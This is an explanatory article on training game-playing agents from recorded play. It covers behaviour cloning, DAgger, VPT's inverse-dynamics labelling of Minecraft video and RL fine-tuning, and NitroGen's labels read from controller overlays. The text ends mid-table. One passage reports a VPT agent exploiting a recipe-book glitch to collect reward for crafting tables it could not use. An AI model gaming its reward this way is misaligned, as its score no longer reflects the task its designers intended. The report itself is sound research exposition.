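# Gameplay recordings as training data for imitation-learning agents, compared with web text

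## How an agent learns from recorded play

Imitation learning trains a computer program, called an agent, to act by copying recorded demonstrations. The agent takes in observations, such as a camera image or a game screen, and outputs actions, such as a steering angle or a key press. Researchers have used the method for drones, self-driving cars, board games and video games. Video game recordings interest them because people already spend a great deal of time moving, aiming, navigating and handling tools in simulated worlds, and many of them post the footage online. If agents could learn from this footage, they might pick up the skills of an embodied agent (one that perceives and acts from a position in a physical or simulated space), much as language models learned to write from web pages.

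Gameplay footage shows what happened on the screen but usually not which buttons the player pressed. *Pixels to Keys* (2026) points out that gameplay video is abundant on the internet, but very little of it comes with a record of keyboard and mouse input. Training on text does not have this problem. Much of the work on learning from gameplay is an attempt to supply the missing inputs.

### One second of play

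For *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) paid people to play a modified copy of Minecraft, a game of survival and building in a world made of blocks. The game advances 20 times a second, and at every step the modified copy saved the current picture to a video file and the player's inputs to a separate text file.

Suppose one of those players walks up to a tree and begins to chop. The second contains 20 steps of 50 milliseconds each. For the first nine the W key is down and the player walks forward. For the next four W stays down while the mouse slides to the right, which turns the view towards the trunk. Then come two steps with no input at all, and for the last five the player holds the left mouse button and hits the tree. (A log takes 60 such steps in a row, or three seconds.)

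The picture at step t is the observation, o_t, and the input at that step is the action, a_t. At 20 steps per second, one second of play is a list of 20 pairs, (o_1, a_1) to (o_20, a_20), and an hour gives 72,000 pairs. The action in each pair, called the action label, records the key, button, mouse or joystick input for that video frame.

A single action can combine several inputs, since a player may run, turn and strike in the same twentieth of a second. Baker and colleagues allowed 20 buttons, each on or off, and sorted mouse movement along each axis into 11 bins, narrow for small movements and wide for large ones. That makes about 127 million combinations per step, though many are pointless, such as walking forwards and backwards together. *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning* (Yue, Salia and colleagues, 2026) handles the same problem across many games by splitting each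 action into eight tokens, the units a model predicts one at a time. Four tokens are for keys, two for mouse movement and two for mouse buttons.

The format varies between collections. *AceAction-5M* (2026), a dataset of play in 3D games, uses 16 steps a second for the recordings its makers collected themselves. Reka, an AI company, publishes recordings of the shooter Counter-Strike 2 at 48 frames a second. Each frame has a string of letters for the active keys, or a hyphen if there is no input.

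That hyphen stands for a null action, a time step in which the player presses nothing. Null actions made up 35% of players' actions in the Minecraft recordings, because players wait for things to finish, pause to think, or step away. Early versions of the agent that Baker and colleagues trained did nothing far more often, frequently in over 95% of steps. To correct this, the team deleted null actions from the training data, and eventually found that deleting only runs of three or more worked best.

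### What the training minimises

The agent learns a policy π, a function that takes observations (here, video frames) and returns a probability for each possible action. The probability it gives to action a_t after frames o_1 through o_t is written π(a_t | o_1, …, o_t). The policy cannot use later frames because they do not exist yet during live play.

Behaviour cloning is the simplest form of imitation learning. It treats the whole matter as supervised prediction: given what was on the screen, predict what the demonstrator did. Training adjusts the policy to make this sum as small as possible over all recorded steps:

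minimise Σ_t −log π(a_t | o_1, …, o_t)

If the policy gave a probability of 0.9 to the player's first strike at the tree in the example, that step adds about 0.1 to the sum. If it gave the strike a probability of only 0.01, the step adds about 4.6. Training lowers the sum, so it shifts the policy's probabilities towards the player's habits. The formula contains no term for winning, or even for staying alive, so a policy that copies a hesitant player perfectly will also hesitate.

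A low sum also doesn't guarantee good play. Players hold keys down for many frames, so a policy that is given the earlier key presses may score well by repeating the last one regardless of what is on the screen, which is one form of causal confusion.

The same formula describes how a language model learns from text, with the words so far in place of the frames and the next word in place of the action. OpenAI, where Baker and colleagues did their work, made this comparison when it announced the project, noting that the "action labels" in language are simply the next words in a sentence. Nobody has to annotate a web page, because the words the model must learn to produce are already on it.

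A model can learn to predict the next frame from ordinary gameplay video, but an agent has to output key presses and mouse movements. If the recording doesn't include those inputs, there is no a_t to put into the formula, and even a thousand hours of video add nothing to the sum until a person or a model labels the actions.

Two further kinds of training often follow behaviour cloning. One is fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on a smaller, more specific dataset. Baker and colleagues, for instance, trained a policy on many kinds of Minecraft play, then fine-tuned it on recordings of people building a simple house.

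In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error instead of from a demonstrator, using a reward, a number that goes up when it does something desirable. This method has produced superhuman players, but someone has to extract the reward from the game, and *Pixels to Play* (Yue, Green and colleagues, 2025) notes that this typically limits the approach to one game at a time. The agent also has to succeed by chance before there is anything to reinforce. If an agent standing in front of a Minecraft tree chooses at random at each step whether to hit it, the probability of making the 60 consecutive hits needed for a log is one half to the 60th power, less than one in a billion billion. An agent trained to copy people starts out hitting trees because the people it copied did.

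### From ALVINN to MineRL

Imitation learning is older than most of the games it is now applied to. *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1988) described a small neural network that took images from a camera and a laser range finder and returned the direction a vehicle should travel. That first version learned from simulated images of roads. In Pomerleau's later *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, the network learned from a human driver's reactions, and it took under five minutes to learn to steer a converted van.

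Three decades later, Guss, Houghton and colleagues (2019) released *MineRL*, an early large collection for games. It has over 60 million labelled pairs from Minecraft, or a little over 800 hours at 20 steps a second. Labelled recordings have since grown well past that, and *AceAction-5M* has roughly 5,180 hours.

### Why small mistakes add up

In behaviour cloning, the policy learns only from situations the demonstrator got into, but once it plays by itself, its own actions determine what it sees next. After one wrong turn, it may face a wall that the demonstrator never faced. It has no example to copy there, so it makes another mistake and ends up in a situation even less like the recordings. This problem, known as compounding error, also applies to language models in principle, and more footage does not automatically fix it.

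*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the standard account of how much worse than the expert an imitating agent can perform. Suppose a task lasts T steps, each with a penalty between 0 and 1, and the agent departs from the expert's choice with probability ε per step, measured on the situations the expert visits. The agent's total penalty can then exceed the expert's by as much as εT².

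The squared term arises because the policy might make a mistake at any of T steps, each with probability ε, and a single mistake may spoil every remaining step, of which there are up to T. The expected number of spoiled steps is therefore at most roughly T × ε × T, or εT².

For one minute of play at 20 steps a second, T is 1,200. If the policy errs once in 10,000 steps, ε is 0.0001 and the bound is 0.0001 × 1,200 × 1,200 = 144. In the worst case, the agent loses the equivalent of 144 steps, or about seven seconds of play, although it would average only 0.12 errors a minute if it stayed in familiar situations.

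The figure of 144 is a worst-case ceiling, and in most games the actual number is lower because a player who bumps into a wall can usually turn round. The ceiling also soon stops being informative as the error rate rises. At an error rate of one in a hundred, the formula gives 14,400 steps, but a minute has only 1,200.

Still, the growth with the square of T does occur in some tasks. Ross and colleagues cite an example by the researcher Matti Kääriäinen in which a model predicts a sequence one item at a time, each from the one before. One mistake makes every later prediction wrong until a second mistake happens to reverse the first. An exact formula gives the expected number of mistakes, which is about 67 for the same T and ε.

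The remedy that Ross and colleagues proposed is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". It works in rounds:

1. The expert plays, and the policy trains on the recording by ordinary behaviour cloning.
2. The policy plays, and gets into whatever situations its own mistakes lead to.
3. The expert states, for each of those situations, what the right action would have been.
4. The new pairs join the old ones, the policy trains again on everything, and the next round begins.

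The training data now include the wall. If the policy has an error rate of ε in the situations it gets itself into, the number of steps it loses relative to the expert grows only as uεT, where u is the most steps one wrong action can lose if the expert takes over immediately. With u = 1, the policy loses 0.12 steps over the minute of play instead of 144. If the expert needs a full second, or 20 steps, to recover from a mistake, the loss is 2.4 steps.

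The comparison slightly overstates DAgger's advantage, since a low error rate is harder to reach in the situations the policy creates than in the expert's, and the full guarantee adds a constant. The advantage also depends on the agent being able to recover from mistakes. If one wrong step can send it off a cliff with no way back, u can be as large as T, and the bound again grows with the square of T. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) later proved that, for a class of problems with a consistent expert, being able to query the expert gives no advantage over plain behaviour cloning in the worst case.

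Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two games, using simple linear models that are now dated. The first was Super Tux Kart, a racing game on a track that floats in space, for which a human supplied the correct steering. Behaviour cloning did not improve with more laps, because the laps were nearly all alike and none showed how to recover. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the kart had stopped falling off the track.

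In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that could simulate the future of the game. It always jumped over obstacles from a good distance, so the cloned policy never learned what to do when standing right next to one, and Mario often got stuck there. Adding more expert play to the training data did not help, but adding data from the spots where Mario got stuck did.

Much larger models have followed, but the remedy remains in use. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes DAgger as a standard method against compounding error. Yue and colleagues (2026) had people take over from the agent when it got stuck and added those corrections to the training data.

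DAgger is hard to use with existing footage because it needs the expert to be available during training. *Playing Minecraft with Behavioural Cloning* (2020), an entry in a competition that allowed no data beyond the recordings supplied, ruled the method out for this reason. Someone who uploaded a video years ago cannot say which key to press in a situation that only the agent has reached. Fixed recordings can at best offer a variety of play. A beginner who walks into a wall also has to walk out of it, so recordings of clumsy play may be more useful than the Super Tux Kart laps suggest, provided that they include the keys pressed.

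### Four ways to get the keys

The most direct way to get gameplay labelled with the players' actions is to pay people to play and record their inputs. The labels are then exact and the organisers can choose the games, but they must pay for every hour of play they record.

A platform can instead log inputs from people who are playing anyway. PLAICraft, a multiplayer Minecraft platform built by He, Weilbach and colleagues (2025), recorded over 10,000 hours of play from more than 10,000 participants, with video, sound, mouse and keyboard aligned to the millisecond. Only the platform's operator can collect data this way, and only from the day logging starts.

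The other two ways start from existing video. Some people publish their play with an input overlay, an on-screen picture of the controller or keyboard that shows their inputs live. *NitroGen* (2026) trains a model to read the actions off these overlays. This labels old footage, but only the parts that have an overlay.

When a recording doesn't include the player's actions, they have to be inferred from the video. If the view swings to the right between one frame and the next, the player probably moved the mouse to the right. An inverse dynamics model predicts each action from the frames before and after it, and the agent is trained on these predictions as pseudo-labels. This makes by far the largest stock of footage usable for training, although the labels are sometimes wrong.

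## Minecraft videos labelled by a model: VPT

OpenAI's Video PreTraining (VPT) was the first large attempt to train an agent on gameplay video from the web. Baker and colleagues published it in 2022, and its results are now dated, but developers still use its method for supplying the keyboard and mouse inputs that the videos lack.

The VPT team paid freelancers $20 an hour to record their play. At that rate, 70,000 hours of labelled play would have cost $1.4 million. Instead, the team used about 2,000 hours of recordings to train an inverse dynamics model (IDM), which infers a player's inputs from the video. The IDM then labelled 70,000 hours of footage from the web, and the team trained a policy on these pseudo-labels by ordinary behaviour cloning.

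### Guessing the keys from the video

For most of the recordings, the freelancers had no set task and played survival mode as they normally would, starting with nothing and gathering or making everything they used. Some sessions consisted mainly of chopping trees. The IDM trained on 1,962 hours of these recordings.

The IDM can use the frames that follow an action, which a policy cannot. It takes in 128 frames (6.4 seconds of play) at a time, each shrunk to 128 by 128 pixels, and returns an action for each one. Its first layer combines each frame with the two before and two after it. Baker and colleagues found this layer extremely important, which makes sense because a turn of the mouse shows up only as a difference between frames.

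The last frames of a clip have hardly any later frames to help with the guess, so the team slid the 128-frame window along each video in steps of 64 frames and kept only the labels for the middle 64 frames in each window.

The IDM got 90.6% of key presses right on recordings held back from training, even though this footage came from the same modified copy of the game as the training data. Its predictions accounted for 97% of the variation in how the players moved the mouse (R² = 0.97). Nobody can measure the error rate on the web videos, because the true inputs are missing.

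### Why inferring an action is easier than predicting it

Suppose a player is standing still, with a tree to the left and a cave to the right. Nothing on the screen shows which way the player will turn. To predict the next mouse movement, a policy has to model what people in this position tend to want, and even a perfect policy can only give probabilities. If the view has swung left half a second later, anyone watching can tell that the mouse moved left.

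The IDM therefore has to learn how the game responds to inputs, which is much simpler than what the policy has to learn, how people behave. When Baker and colleagues trained both kinds of model on the same recordings, the IDM was about a hundred times as efficient with data.

*On the Sample Efficiency of Inverse Dynamics Models for Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning* (Morin, Byeon and colleagues, 2026) explains when this advantage should appear. In one example, an expert moves through a maze, always taking the correct route and never walking into a wall. A change in position of (1, 0) means the action was "right", and (−1, 0) means it was "left". An IDM only has to subtract one position from the other, and the same subtraction works in every maze. No simple rule gives the route, so the policy more or less has to memorise it.

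In the maze tests, a linear IDM (one that only takes weighted sums of its inputs) became perfect given enough examples, but no number of examples made a linear policy perfect. A larger neural network could learn the route, but it needed more data than the linear IDM, and this difference grew with the size of the maze.

Randomness in the expert's choices also favours the IDM. Suppose the agent has to cross an open grid from the top left corner to the bottom right. Any mixture of steps right and steps down is equally short, so an expert might as well toss a coin at each step. A policy has to estimate the odds of that coin from examples, but an IDM can read each action off the resulting move. Morin and colleagues express this with entropy, H, a measure of uncertainty:

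H(a | s, s′) ≤ H(a | s)

Here s is the situation before the action a, and s′ is the situation after it. Knowing s′ never makes the action more uncertain on average, and usually makes it less uncertain. When the expert in the grid acted more randomly, behaviour cloning from a few examples performed worse, while a policy trained on an IDM's labels performed almost as well as before.

The advantage doesn't hold in every game. Morin and colleagues also compared the two methods on 16 simple video games from the Procgen benchmark. Labelling with an IDM worked far better in nine and brought little or nothing in the other seven. On average, the gains were larger in games where the character moves only when the player presses something than in games where momentum, gravity or a moving platform can also move it. VPT's figures may therefore be too optimistic for, say, a racing game, where the car keeps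 rolling after the player lets go of the key.

### From 270,000 hours of web video to 70,000

The team searched the web for videos using phrases such as "minecraft survival for beginners". It threw out videos whose titles or descriptions contained words like "ps4", "timelapse" or "multiplayer", because it wanted footage of one person playing on a computer with a mouse and keyboard. This left about 270,000 hours of video.

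Much of this footage was still unsuitable. Many videos had a channel logo or the player's face in a corner, and others showed creative mode, in which players get unlimited materials. Baker and colleagues thought a large enough policy would probably cope with such footage, but filtering it out was simpler and saved computing time.

For VPT, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, were paid a cent per image to sort video stills into three groups: clean survival mode, survival mode with something laid over the picture, and everything else. Survival mode is easy to recognise from the rows of hearts and chicken drumsticks at the bottom of the screen. The work cost $320 and yielded 8,800 labelled images.

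The team used these images to train an automatic filter. An existing vision model, CLIP, turned each image into a list of numbers, and a standard classifier learned to separate the clean images from the rest. The team ran the filter on three frames per second of every video and kept only videos in which at least 80% of those frames were clean. It then smoothed the results, so that a single odd frame wouldn't split a clip, and saved every clean stretch of five seconds or more. That left about 70,000 hours, roughly a quarter of what the search had found. The team estimated that it could have collected over a million hours.

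### What the cloned policy could do

The policy had 0.5 billion parameters and nearly the same design as the IDM, except that it had no access to later frames. Training took 30 passes through the labelled videos, which lasted about nine days on 720 graphics processors.

Baker and colleagues then let the policy play 2,500 one-hour sessions. It chopped down trees, turned the logs into planks and sometimes turned the planks into a crafting table, which players need to make most other tools. A proficient player takes about 50 seconds, or 970 consecutive actions, to complete this sequence. The policy also swam, hunted animals and ate them, and climbed by jumping and quickly placing a block underfoot, as human players do.

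However, the policy rarely did the useful things. It made 0.19 crafting tables per hour, compared with 5.44 for the contractors, and never progressed to making a wooden tool.

Some of this gap probably comes from the videos, which show every stage of the game. A player who already has a table and a house has little reason to make another table, and a policy that copies the average player will copy this behaviour.

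The fine-tuning results fit this explanation. The team selected about 3,000 hours of videos with descriptions such as "episode 1" or "new world", and kept only the first five minutes of each. After further training on these openings, the policy crafted 5.5 times as much but showed no new skills. After fine-tuning on about 420 hours of contractors building simple houses, the policy crafted 59 times as much as before and began to make wooden tools, then stone ones. Those recordings also had true action labels and came from the same version of the game used for testing, so the choice of task may not fully explain the larger improvement.

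The team also had trouble telling whether training was going well. After seven passes through the web videos, the policy's predictions on the contractors' recordings began to get worse, which would normally be a sign to stop. Its play stopped improving about a third of the way through training. Yet the longer it had trained on web video, the better it played after fine-tuning on house-building.

Before fine-tuning, a model with 71 million parameters played better than the one with 0.5 billion and made a few wooden tools. After fine-tuning, the largest model played best and the smallest played worst. Baker and colleagues suspect that the large model had adapted too closely to the look of web videos, and that a little training on footage from the real test environment corrected this. If so, the figure of 0.19 tables an hour understates how much the policy had learned.

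The policy also had no way to take instructions. About 17,000 hours of the videos had captions of the players' commentary, so the team tried to add this ability by fine-tuning a smaller policy with the captions as an extra input. When given sentences such as "I'm going to collect seeds", the policy collected more seeds. Similar sentences worked for wood and dirt, but those about hunting or gathering flowers had no effect. When the policy had the materials for a stone pickaxe and was told to make a wooden one, it often made the stone one anyway, as most players with those materials would.

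### How much data it took

The project was based on the assumption that a small set of labelled recordings is more useful for training an IDM than for training a policy. To test this, Baker and colleagues trained policies on between one hour and the full 70,000 hours of data. Policies trained on up to 1,000 hours learned from the contractors' true inputs, while those trained on 5,000 hours or more learned from web videos with pseudo-labels.

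Without fine-tuning, policies made crafting tables only when trained on more than 5,000 hours of video. After fine-tuning on house-building, the policies trained on the most video made tables and wooden tools orders of magnitude more often than those trained on little. Only the policy trained on all 70,000 hours made stone tools.

The stone tools may be due partly to the size of the model as well as to the extra video. To save computing time, the team used the 0.5-billion-parameter policy only for the largest amount of data, and models with 71 million parameters for all the smaller amounts. In the comparison of model sizes, the larger model also did better after fine-tuning.

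The team also tested how good the IDM needs to be. They trained several IDMs on different amounts of contractor play, had each one label the early-game videos, and cloned a new policy from each set of labels. When the IDM had been trained on less than 10 hours of contractor play, the policy crafted nothing. The policy made crafting tables only when the IDM had at least 50 hours, and going beyond 100 hours brought little or no further gain.

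One possible reason is that scattered labelling errors matter less when there is a lot of video, since the policy learns what players do most of the time in a given situation. More video wouldn't help with a systematic error. If an IDM always missed a certain key, the policy would never learn to press it.

The often-repeated claim that VPT needed only $2,000 worth of labelled data comes from multiplying 100 hours by $20 an hour. This is an estimate of what would have been enough, and the team did not rerun the full project to confirm it. The team spent about $40,000 on the recordings for the IDM and about $160,000 on contractors in total, including house-building, measurements of human play and recordings it never used. None of these sums includes the cost of computing.

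### Imitation as a starting point for exploration

Researchers usually help a reinforcement-learning agent find its first reward by encouraging random actions, but in Minecraft these almost never produce even a log. A policy cloned from human play tries variations on that play instead.

Baker and colleagues tested this by having the agent try to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes of starting in a new world. The agent has to collect logs, turn them into planks and sticks, build a crafting table, and make a wooden pickaxe to mine stone. It needs a stone pickaxe to mine iron ore, a furnace to smelt the ore into ingots, and an iron pickaxe to mine diamonds. The sequence usually takes a proficient player over 20 minutes.

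The agent earned a reward for every item along the way. A crafting table was worth 1 point, an iron pickaxe 4 and a diamond pickaxe 8, while bulk goods such as planks earned a fraction of a point each. A complete set came to 40 points. To save computing time, the team used a policy with about 248 million parameters for this stage. With four different set-ups, the agent got this far:

| Starting point | What the agent learned to obtain |
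|---|---|
| Random policy | Sticks now and then, by breaking leaves; never logs reliably |
| Policy cloned from all the web video, with a KL penalty | Everything up to iron ore and furnaces, but no iron ingots |
| The same policy after early-game fine-tuning, without a KL penalty | Logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables |
| The same policy after early-game fine-tuning, with a KL penalty | Everything, including a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of episodes |

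Training the policy to imitate the web videos gave it a wide range of skills, most of which it rarely used. Fine-tuning on early-game videos made the agent perform the opening moves often enough to collect its first rewards regularly. Reinforcement learning then joined the skills into a sequence that achieved a goal, which imitation alone had not done.

The choice of videos for the middle stage also affected the results. In a preliminary test, an agent that started from the house-building policy earned rewards faster at first. The agent that started from the early-game policy overtook it after about 800,000 episodes and was more likely to smelt iron, so the team used the early-game policy for the main experiment.

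### What the KL penalty does

Reinforcement learning can destroy skills before the agent has any use for them, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The policy had trained on videos of people smelting iron, so it may have learned something about using a furnace, but it never got that far in its own play. During its first hundred thousand episodes, the agent is still getting better at chopping trees and gets no reward for keeping the furnace skill, so training may overwrite it.

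To prevent it, Baker and colleagues kept a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning and penalised the agent for moving away from it. The penalty was

L = ρ · KL(π_pt, π_θ)

where π_pt is the frozen policy, π_θ is the policy in training and ρ sets the strength of the penalty. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities differs from another. It is zero when the two policies give every action the same probability.

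Suppose the agent is in front of a furnace, and the frozen policy assigns a probability of 0.1 to opening it at each step. If training lowers this to 0.001, the divergence is about 0.37. If training raises it to 0.2, the divergence is only about 0.04. The penalty is therefore small when the agent takes an action more often, but large when it almost stops taking an action that the frozen policy would sometimes take.

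The penalty also guides exploration. When the agent has not yet learned from the reward which action is best, the penalty pulls it back towards what a person would probably do. In VPT, the penalty replaced the usual bonus for acting randomly.

A penalty that stayed strong would keep the agent from becoming much better than the people it copied. The team therefore started ρ at 0.2 and multiplied it by 0.9995 after each of roughly 4,000 rounds of training, lowering it to about 0.03 by the end. Without any penalty, progress stalled after 100,000 episodes, and the agent only obtained the four items it could already make at the start.

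### How the agent compared with people

The final agent made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of its ten-minute episodes and found diamonds in almost 20%. In the same time, the contractors made an iron pickaxe in 57% of episodes and found diamonds in 15%. The contractors made a diamond pickaxe more often than the agent, in 12% of episodes compared with 2.5%. Earlier agents had found diamonds about 0.1% of the time, in longer episodes and with simplified controls.

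The comparison somewhat favours the agent. The instructions gave the contractors 20 minutes for the task, so they had less reason to hurry through the first ten. The agent had practised this one task for about 1.4 million episodes, or more than 26 years of continuous play.

An agent trained with a reward can also learn the wrong behaviour, even if it starts from human habits. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of stories about unexpected behaviour in AI systems, describes an example from VPT. If a player clicks an item in the recipe book and closes the inventory at the right moment, a glitch makes the item appear in the inventory without being crafted. The player can't use the item, but the reward function counted it. An agent that started from the general policy learned to exploit this glitch and collected points for unusable crafting tables.

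The agent that started from the early-game policy did not get stuck exploiting the glitch, perhaps because its habit of crafting things properly was stronger. With real tools it could go on to earn much larger rewards than the glitch gave. Dharna and colleagues, who include Jeff Clune from the original team, write that the glitch kept the other agent from learning even the steps towards its first pickaxe. This is hard to reconcile with the 2022 results, in which the agent with that starting point got as far as iron ore.

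A later study by other researchers, *Interpretability in Action* (Jucys, Adamopoulos et al., 2024), examines how the finished agent makes its decisions. The agent has access to only the last 6.4 seconds of play, although a successful run takes three to ten minutes. It seems to keep track of its progress by using the last few frames and a few informative earlier ones, such as those showing the message that appears when it makes a stone pickaxe.

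They also found a mistake that success rates would not reveal. When they held a villager in brown clothes in place under some leaves, the agent mistook the villager for a tree trunk and punched it to death in roughly 30% of episodes. Villagers who were free to move usually ran off first. The agent had evidently learned to recognise trees partly by something brown under something green, which nearly always works in ordinary play. Jucys and colleagues studied only the agent that had been through every training stage, so their result can't show whether the error came from imitation or from the reward.

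### After 2022

Baker and colleagues released the contractors' recordings and the trained models, and researchers still use the recordings. *GameWAM* (2026) and *Completion at the Boundary (CaB)* (2026) both train on them. Dreamer 4, the agent in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), used them to learn to obtain diamonds without playing the real game during training. The labelled web videos, which are by far the larger part of the data, stayed private. A project collaborator confirmed this when roger-creus (2024) asked for them on the project's GitHub page in *Access to youtube data labelled by the IDM*.

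VPT's method has been adopted more widely than its data. Morin and colleagues list versions of the method for self-driving cars, computer-use agents and robots, and other researchers have trained a single IDM to cover many games. The company si.inc applied it to recordings of people working at computers, training an IDM on 40,000 labelled hours and using it to label 11 million more. That is about 275 hours of video labelled by the IDM for each hour it was trained on, compared with about 36 in VPT.

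## Controller displays in online videos: NitroGen

VPT's inverse dynamics model learned how Minecraft responds to each input, so it can't label other games. Extending the method to another game would require recording people playing that game too. Researchers at NVIDIA and four American universities avoided this by using videos with an input overlay, usually a picture of a gamepad in a corner of the screen. They trained one model to read the overlays, then trained a policy called NitroGen on the resulting action labels. They released NitroGen in December 2025, and the paper received an honourable mention for best paper at the computer vision conference CVPR 2026.

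Reading an overlay requires knowing what controllers look like, but nothing about the game, so a single model could label more than 1,000 games. An overlay also shows presses that have no effect. If a player presses jump while the character is already in the air, the game may look the same, in which case an IDM can't detect the press, but the button on the overlay still lights up.

### Where the videos came from

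Input overlays first became popular among speedrunners, who compete to finish games as fast as possible, and have since spread to other players of action games, expert and casual. The NitroGen team searched for such videos by keyword and chose a varied set so that no single game would dominate. According to The Decoder's *Nvidia wants to create universal AI agents for all worlds with NitroGen*, the videos came from YouTube and Twitch, though the fact that they are publicly available doesn't determine who may train on them.

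The search yielded 38,739 videos from only 818 people, whose habits therefore shape the whole dataset. The videos average 1 hour and 50 minutes each, which makes about 71,000 hours in total, or 87 hours per person.

### From a picture of a controller to an action label

The program first has to find the controller, which can be any size and almost any design. The team collected about 300 pictures of common controllers as templates. For each video, the program takes 25 frames and compares them with every template, looking for distinctive points that appear in both images. A match counts only if a single combination of moving, scaling and slanting the template lines up at least 20 of these points with the same points in the frame. The program then crops the area that matches best.

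A segmentation model, which assigns the parts of an image to categories, takes two consecutive cropped frames and outputs whether each button is pressed and where each joystick is on an 11 × 11 grid. The team found that this worked much better than predicting the joystick's coordinates directly.

The final joystick values are finer than the grid. The program traces the stick's outline throughout the video and finds its centre by averaging its position in the frames where it is at rest. It then scales the positions so that the player's furthest pushes count as 1 or −1, ignoring the most extreme 1% so that a few misreadings don't distort the scale.

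The team made labelled examples for the segmentation model without anyone having to play or annotate anything. It fed made-up inputs to the freely available programs that players use to create their overlays, then pasted the resulting controllers onto frames of gameplay. Because the team had chosen the inputs, it knew the correct label for every frame. This produced 8 million labelled frames, with varying transparency, controller size and video compression. The supplement to *NitroGen* describes 438 controller designs from four overlay programs, and joysticks that move along smooth paths, as a real thumb would move them.

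### Dropping idle play and hiding the controller

A policy trained on all 71,000 hours chose the null action too often, as VPT's early agents had. When null actions are very common in the data, doing nothing is a safe prediction whenever the right action is unclear. Also, if the agent stands still, the next frame often looks much like the last one, so the policy is likely to do nothing again.

The team therefore kept only stretches of video in which the player pressed a button or moved a joystick in at least half of the steps. This left 55% of the 71,000 hours of footage, or 39,050 hours, which the team rounds to 40,000.

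The rule is coarser than VPT's, which removed runs of null actions but kept the play around them. It probably discards many menus and pauses, but it must also discard some deliberate waiting, such as a player standing still until an enemy attacks, which leaves fewer examples of waiting in the training data.

The team also covered the controller overlay in every video before training the policy, to guard against causal confusion. A policy that could see the overlay might predict actions very well by watching the corner of the screen and ignoring the enemies, but it would then fail when it had to play by itself without the overlay.

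### How good the labels are

To test the labels, the team recorded play in six games along with the true inputs. The segmentation model's button readings were 96% accurate per frame on average, and its joystick readings had an R² of 0.84. Across controller types, joystick R² ranged from 0.92 for the Xbox One to 0.77 for the PlayStation 5, and button accuracy ranged from 98% for the two newest Xbox types to 91% for the PlayStation 4.

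The button figure is less impressive than it sounds, because most buttons are unpressed most of the time and each one correctly labeled as unpressed counts toward the score. The joystick figure is lower than the 0.97 that VPT's IDM achieved for mouse movement, although that result was for a different device in a single game.

The labels would contain some noise even if the controller displays were read perfectly. Overlay programs show inputs with a small delay, so a frame's label can belong to a slightly earlier moment. Players also use different settings, so one may jump with the button that another uses to dodge, and the same push of a joystick may turn the view quickly for one and slowly for the other. The policy's input doesn't include these settings, so its training examples contradict each other. Live chats, progress trackers and requests to subscribe also cover parts of the picture.

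### One frame in, 16 actions out

NitroGen has about 500 million parameters. The team adapted its design from GR00T N1, an NVIDIA model for robots, and removed the parts that handle language and the state of the robot's body. NitroGen takes in one 256-by-256-pixel frame and returns the next 16 actions. Each action consists of 16 buttons and the positions of two joysticks.

Giving the policy earlier frames as well brought no benefit. *NitroGen* explains this by saying that one frame of an action game usually shows enough for the player to decide what to do. Using a single frame also prevents the policy from simply continuing whatever the player was doing before. However, a still picture doesn't show whether a sword is going up or coming down, and an agent without memory has no record of the rooms it has already searched.

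Predicting 16 actions together made the agent's movements more consistent than predicting them one at a time. At 60 actions a second, the 16 actions cover about a quarter of a second of play, during which the agent doesn't react to anything new.

The policy generates its actions by flow matching, a method that turns random noise into an output step by step. In training, the program mixes the recorded actions a with random noise ε:

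x_τ = (1 − τ) · ε + τ · a

Here τ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the recorded actions). Given the frame, the mixture and τ, the policy predicts a − ε, the direction from the noise to the actions. Training minimises the squared error of this prediction.

Suppose the player pushed a joystick to 0.8 and the noise is −0.4. At τ = 0.25 the mixture is 0.75 × (−0.4) + 0.25 × 0.8 = −0.1, and the correct prediction is 0.8 − (−0.4) = 1.2. Following that prediction for the remaining 0.75 gives −0.1 + 0.75 × 1.2 = 0.8, the player's recorded action. In live play there is no recorded action to mix in, so the policy starts from pure noise and takes 16 steps, making a new prediction at each one.

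Flow matching helps when players respond differently to the same situation. If half of them dodge an enemy to the left and half to the right, a policy that outputs the single number with the smallest squared error will output the average, and the agent will walk straight ahead. With flow matching, the output depends on a random starting point, so the agent can go left on one attempt and right on another.

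### Thirty tasks in ten games

The team tested NitroGen on 30 tasks in 10 commercial games, five in 2D and five in 3D. Eleven tasks involved combat, ten involved navigation, and nine depended on something peculiar to one game. An attempt usually lasted a few minutes, and people judged whether it had succeeded. These are the average completion rates, without any fine-tuning for particular games:

| Type of game | Combat | Navigation | Game-specific |
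|---|---|---|---|
| 3D | 61.2% | 55.0% | 56.3% |
| 2D, seen from above | 46.0% | 52.0% | 61.5% |
| 2D, seen from the side | 44.8% | 37.9% | 54.0% |

One policy, trained only on noisy labels from web videos, succeeded in roughly half of its attempts across quite different games. The differences between the cells mean much less because each cell covers few attempts. The policy attempted each task five times, and the row for games seen from above covers only two games with three tasks each, which gives 30 attempts, or about ten per cell.

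The test set-up also suited NitroGen. The team chose tasks in which the opening frame makes it clear what to do, because the policy can't take instructions. They also wrote software that controls the game's clock, and used it to pause the game while the policy computed its next actions. By replaying human inputs, they checked that frequent pauses didn't change how the games behaved. Because of the pauses, the results don't measure how well NitroGen would keep up with a game in real time.

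The games in this test were not new to the policy either. Some have fixed levels that it may have partly memorised from the training videos. The policy did about equally well in games that generate new levels for each attempt, which suggests that it learned more than fixed routes.

### Transfer to games left out of training

To test whether skills carry over to an unfamiliar game, the team retrained NitroGen with one game left out, then fine-tuned it on a limited amount of play from that game. For comparison, they trained an identical model from scratch on the same recordings of that game, with the same computing budget. They did this for two games, a roguelike and a 3D action-RPG. The roguelike is seen at an angle from above and builds new levels for each attempt. In the action-RPG, the player explores a world and fights in real time.

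| Game and tasks | Hours of play from that game | Trained from scratch | Fine-tuned from NitroGen | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roguelike | 60 | 48.1% | 53.0% | 10% |
| Roguelike | 120 | 57.8% | 65.6% | 13% |
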